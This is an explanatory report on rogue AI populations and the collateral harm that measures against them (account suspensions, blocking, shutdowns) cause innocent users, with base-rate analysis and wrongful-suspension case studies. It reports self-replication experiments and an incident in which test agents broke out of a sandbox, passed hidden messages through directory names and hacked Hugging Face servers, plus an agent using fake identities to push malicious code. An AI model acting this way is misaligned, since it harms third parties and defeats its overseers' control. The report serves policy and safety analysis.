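# Collateral costs and public tolerance of drastic measures against rogue AI

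## Rogue AI populations and the measures that could be used against them

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer, its operator and any other responsible person. A rogue population is many running copies of rogue AI that obtain their own computing power, accounts or money. A company can switch off a misbehaving program on its own servers, but if copies are scattered across other people's machines, somebody has to find them and may have to close accounts or cut off networks that many uninvolved people use. The harm to those people is the collateral cost of the measure.

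Nobody has reported a self-sustaining rogue AI population, or a campaign to remove one. Evidence about the costs therefore comes mostly from related fields such as internet enforcement, fraud detection and disease control, and from the AI incidents and shutdowns of 2026.

### What a population would need to persist

The idea goes back to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), METR proposed studying "autonomous replication and adaptation" in July 2023, meaning whether AI agents (models set up to take actions on a computer as well as answer questions) could acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with new obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) described some of the steps, such as earning money through freelance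 work or cybercrime and spending it on more computing power. It also argued that once copies multiply outside human control, it becomes much harder to put an upper limit on the harm, because they could use their earnings to make more copies, improve themselves or train more capable successors.

METR's rogue replication threat model followed in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits it with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Because the definition includes evading shutdown, the burden of removing these agents is part of the problem from the start.

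Such a population would need computing power, money, accounts and network access. A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and software to run it, usually on a machine with a graphics processor (GPU). Air and colleagues put the rent for suitable hardware at $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller models they tested and $5 to $8 for the largest. A copy of one of the smaller models would therefore have to earn roughly $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent, which is a modest sum. It could hardly rent a server or receive a payment without an account, and it could not earn money or spread without network access. Theft can remove some of these needs, since a copy on a hacked server pays no rent and needs no account with the server's owner.

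### How far current systems have come

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested the theft route. In a single prompt, they told a model to break into a server running a web application with one planted weakness, extract the login details and install a complete working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered queries. Excluding refusals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These commercial models could not copy their own weights, which their makers hold, so they installed a version of Qwen, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one GPU, copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it copied itself from a machine in Canada to others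 in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

The targets were deliberately easy to attack. They had no firewall or intrusion detection, they stored passwords where real web applications rarely keep them, and the prompt included the address. Air and colleagues expect that the main difficulty outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs.

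As in an epidemic, a population of rogue AIs grows only if each copy founds, on average, more than one working successor before somebody removes it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a copy makes *n* attempts in its lifetime, then *n* × *p* has to exceed 1. At a success rate of 33%, four attempts are enough. At 6%, the rate that a larger Qwen model reached on the third machine in a chain, it takes seventeen. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intruder, which would leave time for hundreds of attempts. With that much time, growth is limited instead by the supply of vulnerable machines and the quality of their defences, neither of which the experiment measured.

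That supply may soon widen. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the separate steps of replication but make mistakes when doing them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger model, completes the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Such a population might take days to double, but doubling every three days would still mean growing about a thousandfold in a month. The devices would belong to ordinary households, and there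 would be no central point at which to shut the copies off.

Some specialists think the alarm is premature. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, pointed out that the largest models are far too big to move between machines unnoticed, and thought a more realistic worry was criminals using AI to speed up what they already do. The objection about size is strong for frontier models but weaker for small ones. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) demonstrated self-spreading malware driven by a model that fits on a single GPU, provided that the model had outside information to fill gaps in its knowledge. Companies that work with AI also move model weights routinely, so the traffic may not look suspicious there.

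In all these experiments, researchers told the model to replicate, so the results don't show whether a model would try to do so unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, but METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

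### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Four months after METR's assessment period, agents at OpenAI broke out of a test. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit software flaws and prove they succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no internet access and no contact with other agents. However, the agents could use Artifactory, a service for installing software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that by 8 July agents were leaving one another messages in the names of directories on Artifactory and had found flaws in it that let them reach the open internet.

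On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed in public. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next three days agents combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which a Redwood Research researcher also worked on, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

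Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they had already worked out how to compute the flag for any task. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, since they assumed it would reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

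Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. They stopped the test runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models and secured the weights, although one overlooked version was found on 29 July.

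The agents met the four needs only in part. They obtained network access and other people's accounts, and ran small control programs on other people's servers, but they had no income. OpenAI does not mention any copy of the weights leaving the company, so the models still depended on OpenAI's computers, and the agents stopped when OpenAI stopped the runs. This also limited the burden of the clean-up on outsiders. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on the availability of its products, and it bore much of the burden itself through paused training and delayed research. Sourbut (2026) likewise says in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AIs have now broken out of a test environment and into someone else's systems, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

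OpenAI was slow to act, even though stopping a test run is about the least disruptive measure that can be taken against misbehaving AI. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to an earlier ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, then found a fourth that the scan had missed. In an AISI test described in Ahmed's *'Going rogue'* (2026), an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A human maintainer refused. The episode suggests trouble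 for any defence that relies on telling real account holders from false ones.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Much of the press described these events as AI models "going rogue", as Fatimah (2026) does in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Ahmed objects that talk of models "going rogue" or "escaping" suits the companies, because people overlook human responsibility once they think of the software as acting for itself. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of Anthropic's case that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, though it treats the incidents as serious.

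Seth's description does not fit the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's staff had set the agents a test inside a sandbox, and METR found that agents joined the attack after acknowledging in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. The point about responsibility still holds, and it affects who pays for the clean-up. The company is the natural party to pay if an intrusion is its failure, but calling the intrusion the act of a rogue machine makes the cost look more like storm damage, which everyone shares. Defining rogue AI only by whether anyone controls it avoids this problem, because the definition does not depend on what a model wants and still allows a particular firm to be blamed for a system that nobody now controls.

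### The measures, from narrow to broad

Against a population that did get loose, defenders would try to cut off whatever it lived on. A drastic measure is one broad enough to disrupt many people who have no part in the matter. Six kinds come up, roughly in order of breadth:

1. Account suspension: cloud companies, email services and other platforms close the accounts that they suspect rogue AI of using, including some that belong to real customers.
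2. Address and domain blocking: network operators refuse traffic to and from particular internet addresses or site names, which unrelated sites may share.
3. Payment restrictions: banks, exchanges or governments close off ways of moving money, up to a ban on permissionless payment systems such as Bitcoin, which anyone can use without an account approved by an institution.
4. Model shutdown: a developer stops every copy of a model that it can reach, paying customers' copies included, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026.
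5. Data centre shutdown: an operator or a government turns off a whole facility, and everything else running there stops as well.
6. Internet disconnection: a government or its network operators cut a region or a country off from the network.

These measures harm different people. A wrongful suspension affects one account holder, who may lose years of correspondence or a livelihood, while a disconnection affects everyone in the region at once. Few of them would have helped create the rogue population, and few could tell afterwards whether the measure had protected them from anything. Some would have a say as voters or customers. The question is who each measure would harm, and whether those people would agree to it while the population is still small enough to remove. The AI Kill Switch Act has already put part of this question before legislators.

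## How a measure against rogue AI comes to harm innocent users

A measure against rogue AI can harm innocent people in three ways. The defender may mistake a legitimate account or machine for a rogue one. The defender may also find the right target but harm innocent people who use the same address, server or provider. Finally, people may rely on the thing that the defender switches off. A better detector reduces only the harm from mistaken identity.

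### A formula for each route

For mistaken identity, the collateral cost *C* is

*C* = *L* × *f* × *c*

where *L* is the number of legitimate accounts checked, *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of them that the detector wrongly flags) and *c* is the average cost to each person flagged.

For shared infrastructure it is

*C* = *B* × *u* × *c*

where *B* is the number of addresses, servers or providers that the defender blocks, *u* is the average number of innocent users behind each, and *c* is again the average cost per person. The false-positive rate does not appear, so even a perfect detector would leave this cost unchanged.

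The number *u* can be large. IPv4, the older internet address system, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and many internet providers therefore have customers share them. Giotsas and Fayed report in *One IP address, many users* that hundreds or even thousands of people may share a single address. If 10,000 rogue copies sat behind 1,000 such addresses with 500 customers each, blocking the addresses would cut off half a million people. Websites share addresses too. According to the network company Cloudflare, Austrian providers under a court order blocked 11 addresses to stop access to 14 sites, which made thousands of other sites unreachable for two days.

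For dependence, the cost is

*C* = *U* × *d* × *v* × (1 − *a*)

where *U* is the number of legitimate users, *d* the length of the shutdown in days, *v* the value that each user normally gets per day, and *a* the share of that value they can recover by other means. For a single AI model, *a* may be fairly high. Software engineers surveyed in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) mostly said that losing language models would make their work slower, which is some way short of making it impossible. But the obvious substitute for one model is another, so *a* would fall if several developers shut down at once.

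Electricity has far fewer substitutes. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects an emergency shutdown of power and production to disrupt medical, food and water supplies, probably for billions of people. During such a shutdown, *v* also rises with *d*. For example, a hospital with two days of generator fuel loses little on the first day but a great deal on the third. Simple multiplication therefore understates the harm from a long outage.

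A single measure can harm innocent users in more than one way. If a cloud company wrongly suspends a business, it harms both the business and the customers who depend on its service. These harms can be added together, as long as nobody is counted twice.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Suppose that a group of platforms has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are rogue, and that a detector catches 99% of the rogue ones. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are rogue, then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

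| False-positive rate | Rogue accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 999,900 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 99,990 | about 9% |
| 0.001% | 9,900 | about 1,000 | about 91% |

The general formula is

precision = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of all accounts that are rogue (here 0.0001), *t* is the share of rogue accounts that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. Catching every rogue account instead of 99% of them would hardly change the middle row, because legitimate accounts outnumber rogue ones by 9,999 to 1.

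People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the point to computer security and concluded that a useful detector might need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, the bottom row of the table. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach that rate while still catching most intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put the rate for most machine-learning detectors at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. Fraud detection has its own error rates, but these figures suggest that the bottom row is an ambitious target.

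Detectors built for AI agents face the same difficulty. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over by planting instructions in material the agents read. One detector scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well it ranks attacks above innocent sessions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With the same error rates and one attack in 10,000 sessions, it would raise about 2,500 false alerts for every true one.

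The number is not a forecast for rogue AI, because the study tested for hijacked agents rather than a rogue population, and it used a simple detector that the researchers had trained themselves. The detector's precision also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the innocent sessions resembled attacks, and that result probably applies better to rogue AI. Many paying customers now run AI agents that open accounts, rent servers and work through the night, and a search for rogue AI would be most likely to flag those customers.

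Collecting more data on each account may not help either. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person matches by chance 0.5% of the time. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But if the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15 or more of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of one million innocent people.

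### What repeated sweeps do

A defender who wants to eradicate a rogue population has to sweep more than once. Suppose the detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate makes errors that are independent from one sweep to the next. The first sweep removes 9,900 rogue accounts and leaves 100. The second catches 99 of those but flags another 99,890 legitimate accounts. The number of innocent accounts suspended for each rogue account removed therefore rises from about 10 in the first sweep to about 1,000 in the second. After twelve sweeps, the platforms would have flagged roughly 1.19 million legitimate accounts.

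If the detector's errors are perfectly correlated, it makes the same mistakes in every sweep. A second sweep flags no new innocent users, but it also misses the same 100 rogue accounts. Users who won their accounts back on appeal lose them again.

Real errors fall somewhere in between, as breast cancer screening shows. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022), a study of about 900,000 women, found that 8.2% of annual digital mammograms led to a false recall. It estimated that 56.3% of women would have at least one over ten years, close to the 57.5% expected if errors were independent. But the risk varied widely with breast density. Among women in their forties screened every year with a newer three-dimensional technique, the ten-year figure was 31% for those with the least dense breast tissue and 67% for those with the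 most. A false-positive rate that looks tolerable on average can still make a false alarm nearly certain for people whose ordinary behaviour is unusual.

Defenders could instead suspend an account only after several positive results. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, gives the precision after *n* independent positive tests as

precision = *πtⁿ* / (*πtⁿ* + (1 − *π*)*fⁿ*)

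In the example, adding a second test raises precision to 99% if the two tests err independently, because about 100 legitimate accounts and 9,801 rogue ones would fail both. But if half of the legitimate users who fail the first test also fail the second, about 50,000 legitimate accounts fail both and precision is only 16%. Balayla warns that repeating a test under the same conditions may not give an independent result, and recommends a different test for the second check.

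Two checks may not be very different tests if both use language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that whether such agreement counts as excessive depends heavily on the baseline the analyst picks. That is a fair objection to claims about why models agree, but a user wrongly flagged by two detectors is harmed whether or not the detectors' agreement was expected.

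A mistake also does more harm when other systems repeat it. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of them were presumably weak candidates. Still, if platforms use similar detectors, someone who wrongly loses one account is likely to lose others and be left without an alternative.

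### When a measure is worth its cost

A simple rule is to act when

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *s* is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, *H* is the size of the harm if nobody acts, and *C* is the collateral cost. Suppose that each wrongful suspension costs its victim $200. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, *C* is about $20 million. If the rogue population would do $200 million of damage and the measure would prevent 40% of it, the measure is worth taking once *p* exceeds 25%. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, *C* falls to $200,000 and a probability of 0.25% is enough.

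Doctors reason similarly. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it on weak evidence. The same doctor wants to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. In the rule above, the threshold probability is *C* / (*s* × *H*).

Gruetzemacher's similar proposal for AI incidents is that the damage that triggers a class of measures should be roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. This matches the rule only when *p* and *s* are both near 1. If the threat has a 10% chance of being real and the measure would prevent 40% of the harm, then under the rule the threatened harm has to be 25 times the harm the measure would do. For the most extreme measures, Gruetzemacher also asks for very high confidence that the threat is real, which brings the proposal closer to the rule.

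All the terms are uncertain. Precision concerns which accounts are rogue, whereas *p* concerns whether a rogue population exists at all. Investigators may not be able to tell such a population from a criminal gang or a foreign government. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a simulated cyberattack by rogue AI agents, identified attribution as a key need.

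The share of harm prevented, *s*, is easy to overestimate. Removing 99% of rogue accounts does not prevent 99% of the harm if the rest can multiply. If they double every three days, 100 surviving accounts would be back to 10,000 in about 20 days. The share is also likely to be lowest when the harm is greatest, since a capable population is harder to remove. Suppose a rogue population is equally likely to be weak, with $10 million of harm that is 90% preventable, or strong, with $1 billion of harm that is 10% preventable. Multiplying the average harm by the average share gives a benefit of about $250 million, while calculating the benefit in each case and averaging the results gives about $55 million.

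The case for a measure also depends on whether the harm involved can be reversed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental harm justifies more caution towards activities whose damage cannot be undone. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes irreversibility as a loss of flexibility in an uncertain future from irreversibility as the loss of something distinctive. A rogue population that nobody could remove would be irreversible in the first sense, which favours acting early. But some collateral harm is irreversible too, such as deleted records or deaths in a power cut. A reversible version of a measure has a clear advantage where it would work nearly as well. For example, a platform can restore an account that it froze by mistake.

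Then there is the option to wait. Suppose that a week's investigation would settle whether the threat is real, but that by then only a smaller share of the harm, *s*₁, would be preventable. Provided that acting would still be worthwhile after a week, waiting is better when

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × (*s* − *s*₁) × *H*

The left side is the collateral cost the defender avoids if the alarm is false, multiplied by the probability that it is false. The right side is the expected harm that the delay makes impossible to prevent. If *p* is 50% and the other figures stay the same, waiting a week is better as long as at least 30% of the harm could still be prevented afterwards, rather than 40%. Waiting is worth less if the population spreads in the meantime and raises *C*. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for a similar reason, since acting on every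 alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

### Who bears the loss

One objection to all such calculations is that they let one person's gain make up for another person's loss. Under the rule, a collateral cost of $20 million counts the same whether 100 million people lose 20 cents each or 100,000 people lose $200 each. A woman who has a false recall at least belongs to the group the screening is meant to protect, but someone who loses a livelihood to a wrongful suspension may get no more protection from it than anyone else.

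The losses are also unlikely to fall at random. Address sharing is heaviest in Africa and parts of Asia, because North American and European organisations received most of the large blocks of addresses decades ago. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses, even though bots made up a smaller average share of the traffic from shared addresses (7% against 13%). Closer surveillance can widen such gaps much more. If one group in Pollanen's example matched each attribute 1% of the time instead of 0.5%, perhaps because the system watched it more closely, the same formula would flag about 8% of its innocent members, roughly 370 times the rate for everyone else.

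Defenders of cost-benefit reasoning can reply that they don't have to count every dollar equally. They can multiply each group's loss by a weight, larger for groups that are poorer or already bear more of the burden, before adding up the losses. Suppose that 10 million of the 100 million users bear half of the $20 million loss, or $1 each, while the others lose about 11 cents each. Giving the first group a weight of three raises the total to $40 million, and the probability needed to justify the measure rises from 25% to 50%. A cap, by contrast, limits each group's loss however much everyone else benefits. If no group may lose more than an average of 50 cents per person, the defender has to narrow the measure or compensate the first group.

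This answers much of the objection, but someone still has to choose the weights and define the groups. Averages can also hide the worst-affected people in a group. An average loss of $1 across 10 million users might be a loss of $200 each for 50,000 of them, so a cap per person would protect them better than a cap per group. Inaction also harms people, and a fair comparison would weight their losses in the same way. The hardest case is a very large *H*, where a strict cap would forbid a measure that leaves almost everyone better off. An exception for catastrophes would allow that measure, but it would suspend the protection during the most drastic measures, when innocent people stand to lose the most.

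## Mass account suspensions and wrongly flagged users

Suspending accounts is the narrowest of the six measures, and platforms already do it on a large scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Banks and benefit agencies have run similar systems for years. Some have had to review past decisions, and the reviews show how the systems came to flag innocent people.

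### From signal to appeal

In a typical automated suspension, a system collects signals about an account, such as where its owner logs in, how many other accounts they open and what they upload. It combines these signals into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the platform acts, often by locking the whole account. It then notifies the user, who can appeal.

Lawful users of AI agents can be wrongly flagged at the first step, because their agents behave much as a rogue copy would. For example, a platform might give an account 2 points for connecting from a data centre, 2 for being active around the clock, 2 for opening several accounts within an hour and 1 for a new payment card, and suspend any account with at least 6 points. A small shop whose agent compares suppliers' prices overnight could meet all four criteria and get 7 points, while a rogue copy that runs on a hacked television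 and uses a stolen ten-year-old account might get only 2. Unlike the shop, the rogue copy has a reason to hide what it is doing, so a platform that lowers its threshold in an emergency may suspend many more shops before it catches the copy.

Actual rules use similar signals. Google automatically disables multiple accounts that someone creates at once for abuse, and since June 2023 its policy on misrepresenting identity has also covered concealing one's country of origin. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. Someone who uses a virtual private network (VPN) to route their connection through another place for privacy could trigger such a rule without meaning to deceive anyone. None of these signals shows whether a responsible person controls the agent, which determines whether it is rogue.

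Meta can permanently ban an account on the basis of a single signal. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes two routes to a permanent ban: strikes that add up over a year, and a single violation that Meta considers egregious. Meta has since told the Board that a name, description, profile picture or cover photo can sometimes be enough by itself, according to the Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta's options are also crude, because it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The only penalty on the account short of a permanent ban is losing the right to broadcast live, which many users never do.

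### Two benefit-fraud systems

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Many of its mistakes arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the rest of the quarter, the average would suggest $500 of undeclared income in each week claimed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) found averaged wages in 72% of the 6,872 findings that the agency had reversed by then in cases with some staff involvement.

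Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a partial first review found Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrong 93% of the time, and people still quote that figure as its error rate. In the full review, staff re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled.

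Most of the people cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not tried to cheat. MiDAS had often detected real overpayments and mistaken them for fraud. A detector of rogue AI could easily make the same kind of mistake by correctly identifying an account as automated and then treating automation as proof that nobody was in charge of it.

Cases with an investigator had a lower reversal rate, which suggests that human review helps. But the agency did not assign cases at random, and the ones it sent to staff may have been stronger to begin with. Investigators still let through nearly 10,000 findings that the agency later reversed.

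Notice and appeal did little to correct this. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals. Those who sued the state waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

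The Dutch tax office also mistook errors for fraud when it policed childcare benefit. A parliamentary report in 2020 found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off an investigation, according to Courthouse News. The office then stopped payments or demanded money back, and some parents fell deep into debt. It admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, DutchNews.nl (2020) reported. Using nationality as a risk factor makes wrongful accusations fall more heavily on migrants and their children, even though nationality doesn't show whether someone filled in a form honestly. The authorities also took some children into care as a result of the scandal, and the Dutch government's *Additional support for affected parents with children taken into care* (2022) announced a support team for their parents.

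*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a later inquiry into how this happened, concluded that the government had acted illegally and that MPs and the press had created hype, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A public frightened of rogue AI would probably likewise press platforms to be tough.

The number of compensation payments is an unreliable measure of how many parents the office wronged. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report that the finance ministry paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, a total of at least €600 million.

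### Google's photo cases and the Meta bans

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father, whom it calls Mark, who photographed his toddler's genital infection for a doctor in February 2021. His phone copied the pictures to Google, whose software flagged them as possible child abuse. Google has human moderators check such flags. Two days after Mark took the photos, Google locked his account. It also reported him to the national clearinghouse for abuse material. Police searched his data and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to reach Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked because Google had provided both.

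Mark sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account. The same thing happened to a father in Houston, whose photos were flagged one day after Mark's. Google stood by both decisions. In Mark's case, it said its reviewers had seen no rash in the photos and had found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought the video probably showed a private family moment. The reviewers had looked at the same images as the software. The fathers' correspondence with the doctors would have cleared them, and a detective in Houston quickly cleared the father there after seeing it.

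Google also wrongly suspended an app developer who had uploaded a widely used AI training dataset. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that the dataset did contain child sexual abuse images, but the developer did not know this when he uploaded it. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation and was still locked out of his account for months.

Complaints about Meta grew during 2025. Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, noted that Meta had widened its rules so that it could disable accounts for liking or saving child abuse content. More than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, often for child sexual exploitation. One of them, a former teacher called Ryan in the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, appealed for a month. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked his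 case and confirmed the ban. Instagram restored his account in late July with an apology, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about it. Meta admitted a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one.

These stories can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they cover only people with a grievance who came forward and whom journalists chose to write about. But they show that several checks can fail to catch an error. Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, 6,350 people would have faced a similar accusation.

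Suspension notices have often been too vague for users to contest. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) describes a woman in Toronto who lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026 and was told only that it "doesn't follow our rules". Within minutes of appealing, she was told that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on account bans, many from people who had never learned the reason for their ban or could not appeal at all.

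### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Platforms sometimes publish how many suspensions they reverse on appeal. This table gives Anthropic's figures for three half-years, the earliest from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the second from Anthropic's January 2026 edition:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans reversed |
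|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage tells us how often Anthropic bans the wrong person. The share of appeals that succeed depends on who appeals and on how good the reviewers are:

reversal rate = *e* × *a* × *r* / (*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*)

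where *e* is the share of suspensions that are mistakes, *a* the share of wrongly suspended users who appeal, *b* the share of rightly suspended users who appeal, and *r* the share of wrongly suspended appellants whose accounts the reviewers restore. (The formula assumes that reviewers never restore an account that deserved suspension.) Suppose that 10% of suspensions are mistakes, that half of the wrongly suspended appeal, and that 5% of the others do. If reviewers catch 40% of the mistakes that reach them, the reversal rate is 21%. If they catch only 10%, it falls to 5%. The platform would look more accurate, although the only thing that had changed was that its reviewers had got worse.

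Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The company may have made more mistakes per ban, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. If every reversal corrected a mistake, there were at least 42,000 mistakes in six months. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, about 11% of the time, the total was about 1.2 million.

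The true number of mistakes could be close to the lower figure, since an abuser who opens thousands of accounts may not bother to appeal a ban. But the 70% reversal rate in MiDAS came entirely from cases that nobody had appealed, so the lack of an appeal doesn't show that a ban was correct. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require knowing how many legitimate accounts Anthropic had checked.

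### Closing bank accounts on suspicion

Money-laundering rules give banks a strong reason to drop a customer they are unsure of. The number of customer relationships that firms ended mainly because of financial crime concerns rose from 45,091 in 2016/17 to 453,230 in 2024/25, according to *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. A critic quoted in GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* said nobody believes all of these people are financial criminals. The banks' trade body replied that banks close only a small proportion of accounts, and only after extensive review. Both could be right, because a bank doesn't have to prove anything to end a relationship.

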